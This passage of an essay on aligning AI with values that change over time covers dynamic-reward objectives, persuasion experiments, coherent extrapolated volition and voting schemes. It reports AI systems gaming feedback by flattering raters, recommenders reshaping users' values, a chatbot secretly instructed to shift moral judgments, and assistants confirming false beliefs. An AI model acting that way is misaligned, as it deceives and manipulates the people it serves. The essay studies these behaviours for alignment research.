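Carroll and colleagues express this choice mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes a series of decisions. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon.

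This standard model has only one reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, *R*θ, where θ is a person's "cognitive state", meaning everything about them that affects how they evaluate a step, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule becomes *T*(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), which gives the probability that action *a* leads to the new state *s′* and the new cognitive state θ′. The AI's actions can therefore change both the world and the person who evaluates it. Carroll and colleagues call this model a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process.

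In one of the paper's examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now rates being shown them at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he would rate it at +100. The AI should never show them according to his present values, but always show them according to his altered values. The paper calls this "normatively ambiguous" because no policy is best by every reward function Bob could come to have.

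Most people would side with the unaltered Bob, but the ratings alone don't support that judgment. Bob could give the same ratings if he were dreading therapy that he would later value, and many people would then side with the later Bob. An AI that knew only the reward functions and how they change could not tell the two cases apart.

### Eight objectives and the running example

The paper compares eight objectives, each of which specifies whose evaluation counts at each step. To apply them to the running example, suppose the ratings are yearly scores. The change takes place in the first year, which people judge by their earlier values, and from the second year on everyone has the later values. A year with the change then scores −1,600 by the earlier values and +10,000 by the later ones, and a year without it scores 0. The model was built for one person, but Carroll and colleagues suggest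 that it could also describe the combined preferences of a group. Over ten years, the objectives give these results:

| Objective | Values used to judge each year | Ten-year score of the change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those people hold that year | −1,600 + 90,000 = +88,400 | Accept |
| Final reward | Those people hold at the end | +100,000 | Accept |
| Initial reward | Those people hold at the start | −16,000 | Reject |
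| Natural shifts reward | Those people would hold that year without the AI | −16,000, if they would not have changed | Reject |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those people hold that year, but the AI may not alter how values develop | Not allowed | Reject |
| Myopic reward | Present values, looking one year ahead | −1,600 | Reject |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Either |
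| ParetoUD | All sets people could come to hold, which must agree | −16,000 by the earlier values | Reject |

Real-time reward judges each moment by the values of the people living through it, which sounds reasonable, but the AI's decision then depends on how far ahead it looks. The AI rejects the change over one year, when the total is −1,600, and accepts it over two years, when the total is +8,400. With stronger opposition, the AI would only have to look further ahead before accepting the change. If the 45 opponents rated the change at −6,000 each, the first year would score −268,900, but the total would still be positive after 28 years.

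Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for irreversible changes in values. If people's long-run average reward would be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, an AI that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will always make the change. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have an objective close to this one.

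Final reward ignores Bob's earlier values, so it favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist even if the AI looks only one step ahead. The paper compares this objective to reinforcement learning from human feedback, because annotators rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. A chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts.

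Initial reward protects the 45 opponents only if the developers record people's values before the change. If they record those values afterwards, a return to the old life scores −10,000 a year, and the AI will prevent it even if people somehow begin to want it. The paper calls this "reward lock-in". Updating the AI's model of human values regularly may not help, because people whose values are locked in would express the same ones again.

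An AI that maximises initial reward can also change people's values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate being one. By his initial values, the AI should push him to become a poet and keep him one, however miserable he is. Similarly, if all 100 people in the running example rated a change at +20 beforehand but would rate it at −100 afterwards, the AI would still make the change.

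Natural shifts reward uses the values people would have developed without the AI, so it avoids freezing their current ones. In the running example, the verdict changes if 21 of the 45 opponents would have come round to +20 by themselves, since the total for a year would then be (76 × 20) − (24 × 60) = +80. The AI would have to estimate how many opponents would come round in a world without AI, and Dearnaley doubts that anyone could do this.

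Myopic reward rules out the change because it leaves out the later approval. But a short horizon does not always prevent harmful influence. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately but makes users trust the system less later, so a myopic system would keep recommending it, while one with a longer horizon would stop. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly for this reason. A myopic AI would also be bad at anything that requires planning.

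The two most cautious objectives can forbid almost everything. Constrained real-time reward doesn't allow the AI to alter how people's values develop, which leaves the AI with nothing to do in most of the paper's examples. It would presumably rule out a tutor that got a student interested in history. ParetoUD, which also originated in the paper, allows influence when the AI's policy is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of values a person could come to hold. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI must choose one that can't be made better according to one set of values without becoming worse according to another. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

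ParetoUD has another problem in the running example. Suppose all 100 people rated the change at +20 beforehand and +100 afterwards, but the AI could also have turned them into fanatical defenders of ordinary life, who would rate the change at −60. ParetoUD would rule out the change because people could come to hold these values, even though nobody holds them or ever will. The designers could exclude such values, but they would then have to judge which values are legitimate, which ParetoUD was devised to avoid.

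It also matters whether the rule applies to the group or to each person. If the 45 opponents rated the change at −20 instead of −60, the group's earlier total would be +200. The change would then be positive under both the group's earlier and later values, so it could pass even though 45 people still objected. It would fail if the rule applied to each person.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no correct objective for people whose values change. They are still fairly optimistic, because people often help each other without having settled the question. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the AI knows everyone's reward functions. Learning these from real people would add to the difficulty. More seriously, people in the model rate the AI's actions but cannot directly rate a change to their own values. Some of the 45 opponents might object more to having someone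 alter what they want than to the new life.

### How much AI systems influence people now

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far today's AI systems can change people's minds. Across three of its four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI systems moved people about 14 points towards the position the AI argued for. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, moved people about 8 points, and professional canvassers about 7. Of the people who had opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34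 percent after talking to a human.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on how the AI argued. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People were also very bad at noticing when their partner said something false.

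The effects faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, an AI persuaded people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than canvassers did, but some months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Hackenburg and colleagues registered their plans for the main experiments in advance, but not their plan for this follow-up.

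A smaller study comes closer to measuring values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. It argued for leniency when someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. High ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and low ratings rose from about 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes were still present two weeks later, and ratings of acts that participants had not discussed in moral terms stayed about the same.

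The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings also tend to move that way when people simply answer again. The average for the other acts didn't change, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because high ratings may have fallen while low ones rose. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out. Even so, the title claims more than the study measured. Someone can become more forgiving of one manager without caring less about fairness, and the chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish people.

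*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for harm in people's real conversations with AI assistants. Some users came to believe false things that an assistant had confirmed, and acted on them by ending relationships, moving home or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of these users still held the beliefs. Others sent personal messages that an assistant had written for them and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The study found no case in which an assistant had demonstrably distorted a user's value judgments. But the method could only detect harm that users recognised and mentioned to the assistant, and someone whose values had changed might not see the change as harmful.

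These effects fall far short of a change in basic values. *Constructive Alignment* separates preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence, which are the most stable. A policy opinion can change when someone learns a new fact. Factual claims were important in the persuasion experiments, which suggests that much of the change in opinion happened this way. None of the three studies shows an AI making people stop caring about their families or care only about pleasure.

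For an irreversible choice, though, an AI might not need to change basic values or have a lasting effect. Suppose it talked to the 45 opponents on the day of the decision and persuaded 48 percent of them (about 22 people) to rate the change at +20. The vote would go from 55–45 to 77–23, and the sum of ratings would rise from −1,600 to (77 × 20) − (23 × 60) = +160. The change would then pass under both the majority vote and the sum of ratings, which had previously given opposite results. People would probably defend their opposition to wireheading more firmly than an opinion on a British policy, so 48 percent may be far too high. But even an effect that lasted only a week would be long enough, because by then nobody would still hold the values that might have led them to regret the change.

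This also weakens the protection that initial reward seems to offer. An AI that must follow people's initial values has no reason to change those values after recording them, but conversations with it or other AI systems may have influenced what people say before then.

### Governing how preferences change

*Constructive Alignment* argues that AI developers should control how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, rather than continue to treat those preferences as a fixed target. It borrows from control theory, the branch of engineering that uses feedback to keep a changing system within limits, as a thermostat does for temperature. The aim here is to keep the path of people's preferences within limits.

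The paper's case rests partly on evidence that people often form preferences while answering a question or making a choice. More people favour a medical treatment when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than when the doctor gives the equivalent death rate. So an AI that asked 100 people to rate a universal change would influence their ratings by how it worded the question. People also tend to like an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference at first, so ordinary decisions slightly increase later approval without any drug or implant.

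AI systems can influence people without arguing for anything. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers added simple automated agents to a social network to encourage cooperation between particular pairs of people, and cooperation rose across the whole network. A rule against persuasive chatbots would not cover this kind of influence.

According to *Constructive Alignment*, people's values should develop in a way that is coherent, endorsed on reflection, based on accurate beliefs, protected from manipulation, and "empowering under uncertainty". Universal wireheading would easily meet the first condition, since people with a single desire have no conflicting ones. Whether it met the second would depend on whether the endorsement had to come from people before or after the change. It could meet the third, since people could have accurate beliefs about what had happened to them. The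 framework would therefore have to rule out wireheading mainly through its last two conditions, and a hedonist might not accept that losing power matters to someone in constant bliss.

The conditions work better for judging how someone brings about a change. Secret moral enhancement would fail, because it depends on people not knowing what is happening to them. Pearce's redesign might pass if well-informed parents chose it gradually and their children remained active and able to criticise the redesign. Someone who thinks grief should hurt would still object, and the five conditions would not show that the objection was wrong.

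The paper also rejects the idea that all deliberate influence on preferences is wrong. Schools teach children self-control and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. This is a fair objection to objectives that would forbid an AI to influence anyone. But these programmes have broad support because most people already agree that smoking is harmful and tolerance is good. People don't agree like this about wireheading. A committed hedonist could call attachment to ordinary life a distorted preference that needs correcting, much as a doctor might describe a craving for cigarettes.

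People who disagree about the outcome may still agree that an AI should not lie to voters before a decision or secretly change how they feel. The persuasion experiments suggest checking the accuracy of what AI systems say and limiting how much they say and how fast. However, limiting length and speed reduced the AI's persuasiveness only to that of very good human debaters, and one system could hold millions of such conversations at once.

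### Protecting people's agency

Another approach is to have the AI protect people's agency (their ability to make decisions and act on them) without favouring any particular set of values. This would avoid some of the problems with frozen values, since people could still change their minds.

Deciding what the AI should measure is harder. Counting the futures a person could bring about would be simple, but for someone whose implant has an off switch, the count would include a return to ordinary life that they will never choose. A better measure would also include whether people can understand the alternatives, imagine wanting them and come to want them.

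By that measure, wireheading would reduce the agency of all 100 people in the running example, so the AI would reject it however they rated it. The AI would therefore side with the 45 opponents over the 55 supporters, who might reasonably say that it had put its designers' favourite value ahead of theirs.

Protecting agency can also require conflicting actions for a single person. Alice makes a decision about her own life when she tells her assistant to refuse her later requests for fast food, and another when she later asks it to ignore that instruction. If the assistant had done nothing to change her mind, either answer would respect one decision and override the other. It could have avoided some of the trouble by asking her at the start when, if ever, she would want to be able to cancel the instruction. The 45 opponents and 55 supporters of a universal change could also leave clear instructions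 in advance, but the AI could not follow both.

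## Following what humanity would want after reflection

If people leave conflicting instructions about a universal change, an AI could ask why they disagree. Some may have the facts wrong, and few will have thought about the question for long. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought further, and act where those wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a website about AI alignment, recommends CEV only for projects already very confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal, and advises against it for anyone's first attempt at an advanced AI.

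Yudkowsky explains "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it holds the diamond, which is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. An AI would extrapolate his volition by modelling his mind and predicting what he would decide under better conditions.

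The AI would change the model in four ways. The modelled Fred would know more, think faster (which for Yudkowsky includes thinking more cleverly), and be more like the person he wishes he were. For example, suppose Fred plans to kill a man called Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to be free of hatred one day. The modelled Fred has less hatred and is horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves it out of Fred's volition. Finally, the AI would model people as having "grown up farther together", influencing each other instead of reflecting alone.

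An extrapolated opponent of wireheading would know that, once wireheaded, they would rate it at +100. They could take this into account, but the wireheaded person they might become would not get a vote. Arbital similarly argues against simply predicting what people will think in a thousand years, because by then they might have "accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains."

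It may be hard to inform the modelled opponent without changing them. L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience suggests that someone who has never felt constant bliss lacks relevant knowledge. The AI could let the modelled person try the implant, but the implant would remove every other wish, and they would then approve for the same reason a real wireheaded person would. The AI would need to convey what the pleasure is like without letting it change what the person cares about, and nobody knows whether that is possible. Making people more like the people they wish they were could cause a similar problem. Some people wish they cared less about achievement and more about feeling good, so this step would move them towards wireheading before they had considered it.

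### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far an AI can trust an extrapolation, though he calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them. One is spread, or unpredictability. If the AI can predict only a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas is spread out. Another is muddle, or self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't.

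Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree with the wish once it was explained. At a medium distance, they would need a long education and a lot of argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

Suppose an AI predicts that an opponent of wireheading would come to accept it. The distance between their current view and the predicted one is short if they objected only because they thought the machines would break down, and medium if it would take years of philosophy to persuade them. If they would accept wireheading after reading one book first but reject it after reading a different book first, their volition has a lot of spread. If they would resent being connected but would equally resent anyone who prevented it, their volition is muddled. If there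 is too much spread and muddle, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, instead of guessing.

### Why it is easier to block than to act

Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean strong agreement between people's extrapolated wishes, with no strong disagreement to counter it. Coherence rises with the number of people who agree, how strongly they feel and how settled their views are. It falls as more people disagree, but muddled opposition counts for less. So a weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent.

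The AI would also need more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one, so spread, muddle and distance weaken the case for acting more than the case for prevention. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. This may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake today, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes.

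Universal wireheading is a very specific future, so an AI following these rules would need strong agreement to bring it about and much less to rule it out. The same applies to compulsory moral enhancement. The AI would need relatively little agreement to stop one person from destroying humanity, but much more to do so by changing everyone's character, so it would have a reason to look for other ways.

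Yudkowsky gives no formula for coherence, but a simple one shows how the rules might apply to the running example. It multiplies each person's rating by a number between 0 and 1 for how firm their view remains after extrapolation. If everyone is completely firm, support is 1,100 and opposition is 2,700, as in the sum of earlier ratings, so the AI does not make the change. If support only had to exceed opposition, the AI would make the change once the opponents were less than about 41 percent as firm as the supporters. If support had to be more than three times as strong as opposition, the opponents would have to be less than about 14 percent as firm.

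Some of the 45 might also change sides under extrapolation. If each of them then rated the change at +20, and everyone was completely firm, 36 would have to switch before the AI acted. With ten opponents left against 90 supporters, the two sides would tie at 1,800 (10 × 60 × 3 and 90 × 20), and the AI would not act.

Yudkowsky changed his mind within two days about these rules, which seem to protect opponents strongly, and left both versions in the paper. He now thought the rules should not necessarily be part of the AI's starting design, because if the first rules required compromise on everything, people could hardly ever agree to drop that requirement. He wanted a strong enough agreement to be able to rewrite the rules completely. The AI's first task would be to ask what decision process humanity wants, which might not include special protection for people who object.

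Yudkowsky accepted that 80 percent of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He refused to prevent this with a built-in bill of rights, because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. Instead, he suggested that a "Last Judge" might review the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. He also rejected starting with a separate extrapolation for each individual, because that process could never switch to a collective one, so any mistake in its design would be permanent. A collective process could still choose to give everyone individual control.

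### How much agreement is enough

The requirement that support be three times as strong as opposition was arbitrary. The table below shows the running example's results under other requirements, assuming that everyone is completely firm and that opponents who change sides rate the change at +20.

| Support must exceed opposition by a factor of | Opponents needed to block the change | Opponents who would have to change sides |
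|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 21 |
| 3 | 10 | 36 |
| 10 | 4 | 42 |
| 33 | 1 | 45 |

A high requirement lets a few people prevent something very good. If the change were a cure for ageing that had to apply to everyone in a group of 100, one person who thought that death gives life meaning could keep the other 99 mortal. A low requirement lets a majority do something horrible. Suppose 90 people would each rate enslaving the other ten at +20, and the ten would each rate it at −100. Total support would be 1,800 and total opposition 1,000, so the change would be allowed if support only had to exceed opposition, but not if it had to be twice as large. If the 90 each rated it at +120, their support would total 10,800, and the change would be allowed even if support had to be ten times as large as opposition.

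Humanity's extrapolated wishes can't supply the first requirement, because the AI needs one before it can start. The AI could later revise the requirement based on those wishes, but the result might depend on the first requirement. For instance, a very high requirement could prevent people from agreeing to lower it.

Arbital is fairly optimistic that minorities with strong preferences would get their way. For example, few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. Arbital compares this to a parliament in which members can use most of their limited influence on the issue they care about most. However, according to a 2023 note on the site, such bargaining fails if it starts from a lottery to choose a dictator.

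Arbital also considers what would happen if 90 percent of people were "selfish bastards" who, even after reflection, would approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. It proposes that the AI extrapolate the wishes of everyone who contributed to building it, and let them accept or reject the plan based on all of humanity's wishes. If they reject it, the AI recalculates the plan without the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. If they reject the new plan too, the AI shuts down. The contributors could not substitute their own plan, which limits the temptation to take over, but nobody else would have a veto.

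CEV starts from all living humans. Arbital leaves out animals and the dead because the extrapolated wishes of the living could still give them weight. This may be a reasonable way to avoid a fight over who counts, but people born after a universal change would count only as much as the living cared about them.

Under Arbital's proposal, an AI should usually leave a matter alone when people's extrapolated wishes disagree. If people agree that they don't want a runaway AI to kill them but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them and let them choose their own toppings. If they seem to agree on nothing, the designers have probably chosen a bad definition of what people want. But with a universal option, leaving things alone gives one side the result it wanted, and the 55 supporters would have to live without a change they still favoured after reflection.

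### Whether reflection brings people together

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect agreement. Some disagreements come from factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would correct. Others come from impulses that people would rather not have. He also says that hatreds tend to cancel out because hostile groups want opposite things, while the wishes of people who cared about everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, reinforce each other.

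Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* that more extrapolation could make agreement harder. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a libertarian and a utilitarian may behave much alike in daily life, and their ideologies barely predict whether they are polite or kind. Their ideologies matter more when they vote or give to charity, and most when they imagine redesigning the universe, because one person's ideal universe may be terrible for another. If they became more like the people they wish they were, they might follow these ideals more consistently and so disagree more.

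Armstrong suggests first finding what people agree on, then extrapolating only that. In the running example, everyone might agree now that people should not starve or die in accidents, and the AI could work out what this shared concern implies. The AI would leave out wireheading, because the population is already divided over it. But the AI might then build on errors that nearly everyone shares today. Most ancient Greeks accepted slavery, so an AI that started from what they agreed on might have kept it.

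One commenter replied that the AI would make people consider specific situations they might live in, so abstract ideology would have less influence than Armstrong feared. A Marxist and a libertarian might agree about a particular town more easily than about the ideal society. This seems less promising for wireheading, because people who imagined the same contented person lying in the same room could still disagree about whether that person's life was good. Another commenter pointed out that everyday life pushes people to behave in similar ways without necessarily making their values alike. An AI that removed those pressures might therefore reveal more disagreement than people expect.

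Another commenter joked that everyone expects reflection to prove them right. People assume their opponents had a bad upbringing, missed a key argument or never examined their own contradictions, and will change their minds once someone fixes this. The 55 and the 45 could therefore both support CEV, each expecting to win. Arbital presents this as an advantage. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree on how to measure it, and people who disagree about wireheading might likewise agree on a process for deciding. But physicists have good reason to expect careful measurements to give the same answer, while people disagree about whether careful reflection on ethics would do so.

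### Moral realism and anti-realism

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Anti-realists deny this. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 62 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism and 26 percent towards anti-realism. They divided roughly equally between the main families of moral theory, so most think there are moral facts, but they disagree about what those facts are.

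If realism is true and careful thought reliably discovers moral facts, extrapolation might end the dispute over wireheading. Either the 45 would discover that pleasure is all that matters, or the 55 would discover that it isn't. An AI could instead try to find the moral facts itself and act on them, but it could then impose any mistake it made on everyone. Yudkowsky would rather work through human judgment. He argues that if some moral argument would convince anyone who heard it with an open mind, extrapolation would find it.

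On many anti-realist views, what a person should want depends on the attitudes they start with. Two people could then reflect perfectly and still disagree without either being mistaken. They might also agree, since humans have similar brains and emotions. An AI would have to find out how similar people's conclusions were. If some people still disagreed with the rest, then on these views no further moral fact would show that they were wrong, and the AI would need a fair way to deal with the disagreement.

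William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought doubt that either view justifies much confidence. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they ask whether society will reach a nearly ideal future because most people come to hold the correct moral view and are motivated to act on it. If realism is true, people might never find that view, or might accept it without caring enough to follow it. For example, someone could accept hedonism and still not want to be wireheaded. If realism is false, there is less reason to expect people with different starting values to reach the same conclusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful that groups with different aims could compromise, but they warn that threats or a heavy concentration of power could prevent this. Compromise is also harder when a change must apply to everyone or no one.

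### Learning where our values came from

Extrapolated people would know much more about evolution, which might weaken their confidence in their values. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, some of our values are unjustified because they were shaped by natural selection, which does not track moral truth. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, compare learning this to learning that someone once gave you a pill that made you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you would no longer have a good reason to hold it.

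Like Pearce's supporters, a hedonist could use such an argument against the 45 opponents, whose attachment to reality may exist only because it helped our ancestors survive. But evolution also made food and sex pleasant because they helped people survive and reproduce, so an opponent could use the same argument against the view that pleasure has special value. Dale and Saad describe a version that applies to all our values. That version would leave an AI's designers with no reliable values to give the AI and no reliable way to find better ones.

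Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments matter even for many anti-realists, who don't claim to track independent moral facts but still rely on reflection. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, and that moral facts are whatever people would accept after reflecting with full information. If they would drop the belief about food after learning how it evolved, then it was mistaken by their own standards. Debunking arguments could therefore change people's extrapolated wishes and how far those wishes agree.

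Dale and Saad think it is safer for a powerful AI to change its values too little in response to such arguments than too much. People can correct an overcautious AI later, but they may not survive one that has wrongly concluded that human deaths don't matter. They propose giving power to a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which can act only when a large share of its members agree. As a test, they suggest giving three copies of GPT-4 different moral theories and showing them invented evidence that evolution explains our belief that early death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would stop it.

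Such a parliament would probably never agree to wirehead everyone if one member were a hedonist and another cared about rights. Like Yudkowsky's asymmetry, the design assumes that waiting is safer than acting. Dale and Saad admit that this assumption fails in situations such as driving on a motorway. It might also fail for moral enhancement, if Persson and Savulescu are right that humanity could destroy itself before everyone agrees to it.

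### Options that are on a par

Realists and anti-realists often assume that one option must be better than another, worse, or equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang adds a fourth possibility, which she calls being on a par. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, explains it with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet. Suppose you have tasted both, and neither tastes better to you overall. If they were equally good, adding a little whipped cream to the pie would make you prefer the pie. But you might prefer the pie with cream to the plain pie and still not prefer it to the sorbet. In that case the two original desserts were not equally good, though you can still compare them.

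Ignorance doesn't explain this, because you know how both desserts taste to you. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can create a reason to choose one by committing to it. Someone choosing between two good careers might commit to one of them, and this commitment gives them a new reason to choose it.

Goodman argues that this limits what AI can decide for us. Machine learning systems usually aim to maximise a score, and given any two scores, either one is higher or they are equal, so scores can't represent two options that are on a par. An AI could instead be designed to recognise when options are on a par and ask people to choose. But if a commitment creates a reason only when someone actually makes it, the AI could not replace that commitment with a prediction, however accurate.

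Some people might think that wireheading and ordinary life are on a par. If slightly stronger pleasure would not make them prefer wireheading, they are probably not just indifferent. More reflection would not help them decide, and rating the change at 0 would misrepresent their view. Yudkowsky's AI should then find a lot of spread in their extrapolated wishes. He wanted it to leave options open and wait for humanity to decide, which fits Chang's view quite well.

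Parity is less helpful with a group. Even if the two futures were on a par, some people could commit to wireheading and others to ordinary life, and each side would then have good reasons for what it wanted. Neither side's commitment would give it the right to decide for the other. Many of the 45 would also deny that the futures are on a par, since they think wireheading would be far worse.

### What happens when people deliberate

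Researchers have studied what happens when ordinary people discuss an issue for a few hours or days, and the results depend partly on who takes part. Nobody can run such an experiment on fully informed people who have reflected for centuries.

In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought together more than 500 American voters for a long weekend of discussion, with balanced information and access to experts. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. By contrast, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) had people from a mostly liberal Colorado city and a mostly conservative one discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in separate liberal and conservative groups. People within each group came to agree more, but the gap between the liberal and conservative groups widened.

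An AI extrapolating people who had "grown up farther together" would have to decide who talked to whom, and these experiments suggest that its choice could determine whether they agreed. If it modelled the 55 and the 45 in separate communities, it might find two firm and opposite views. If it mixed them, it might find much more agreement. Yudkowsky would let people's wishes guide the extrapolation, but the AI would need an initial set of social conditions to discover those wishes.

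Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2019) studied moral questions more directly. They asked groups of three people to discuss moral dilemmas and try to agree on a rating. Many groups agreed, including some whose members started with very different views. Agreement was more likely when a group included someone who was confident in a moderate view. However, people may accept a shared rating because the researchers asked for one, without changing their own opinion.

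The best-known study of AI and deliberation is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues. People in Britain wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. An AI system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, then wrote a statement that it predicted the whole group would support, and revised the statement after the group criticised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The revised statements took account of the minority's criticisms.

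The discussions raised agreement within groups by about eight percentage points on average, roughly the effect of four people out of 100 changing sides on an evenly split question. In the running example, if four opponents changed sides, support would rise to 1,180 and opposition would fall to 2,460. The AI would still not make the change, even if doing so required only more support than opposition.

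These were mostly questions about policy, where people with different values can often accept the same answer. A statement that everyone supports may also leave out what they disagree about most. A hedonist and a monk might both agree that "People should be free from needless suffering", but this would not settle whether an AI should wirehead them. Lasting agreement would also be better evidence, since people may return to their old opinions after a discussion ends.

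In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues suggest that such systems could let many more people deliberate and treat them more equally, though they say this would still need empirical, technical and theoretical progress. A useful next experiment for CEV would give mixed groups accurate information about an irreversible change to human nature, let them discuss it repeatedly over several years, and record how strongly the remaining opponents felt. If most of those opponents became more certain, even a larger majority in favor of the change might not be enough agreement to act.

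### What Anthropic tells Claude about ethics

AI companies have to give their systems some guidance before anyone knows whether human values would converge. Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic leaves open whether ethical words refer to a universal moral truth or a privileged consensus among humans, or whether ethics instead depends on culture or has no definite answers. Anthropic wants Claude to treat moral questions with the humility appropriate to open scientific ones.

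The constitution also allows for moral growth. Anthropic does not want Claude's ethics to be limited by the company's mistakes or those of the present, and expects human traditions to keep improving by their own standards. This resembles extrapolation, but Claude is not supposed to act on whatever conclusions it reaches. If its reasoning conflicts seriously with values that most people share, such as opposition to murder and torture, it should suspect the reasoning has gone wrong. If it thinks it understands something that humans don't yet, it should try to persuade them by legitimate argument.

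Where human traditions disagree, Anthropic asks Claude to give special weight to the parts that favour cooperation, compromise and terms that a wide range of people could accept. By that standard, an AI would have little reason to wirehead 45 people who strongly object, even if it came to believe hedonism was true. But a hedonist could say that the standard isn't neutral, because it ranks living together despite disagreement above ending suffering without everyone's agreement.

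## Voting, adding up preferences and bargaining

If an AI can't count on reflection to lead people to agree, it has to decide from the values they hold now. Gabriel opposes building the true moral theory into an AI, partly because designers who found it probably couldn't convince everyone with evidence and argument, so they would end up imposing it on people who rejected it. He would rather look for principles that people with different beliefs can each accept for their own reasons, an idea he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls.

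In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that developers must be able to justify an AI's behaviour to the people it affects, and that AI should be aligned with principles produced by a fair process. The 55 supporters and 45 opponents in the running example would all have a claim to be heard in such a process. It is harder to say which process would be fair to both sides when only one can get what it wants.

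### Principles people might share

Gabriel's first suggestion is human rights. People in most cultures agree that individuals deserve some protection from violence and bodily interference, whether because they think life is sacred or think such protection makes people better off. A rule against altering anyone's body without consent would forbid universal wireheading and secret moral enhancement.

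But the agreement may be narrower than it looks. People widely support rights not to be harmed, but these give an AI little guidance about what to aim for. Rights to receive things, such as health care, give more guidance but have less support. A hedonist could claim that people in agony have a right to relief, and an opponent could claim a right to be left alone. Gabriel cites a 2019 review in which Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Many shared the same principles, including fairness and avoiding harm, but differed in how they interpreted them.

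Gabriel also wants principles to be stable, meaning that people still endorse them after seeing them in practice. This is a sensible test for a tax or a privacy law, but a principle that allowed universal wireheading would pass it because the wireheading itself would make everyone approve of the principle.

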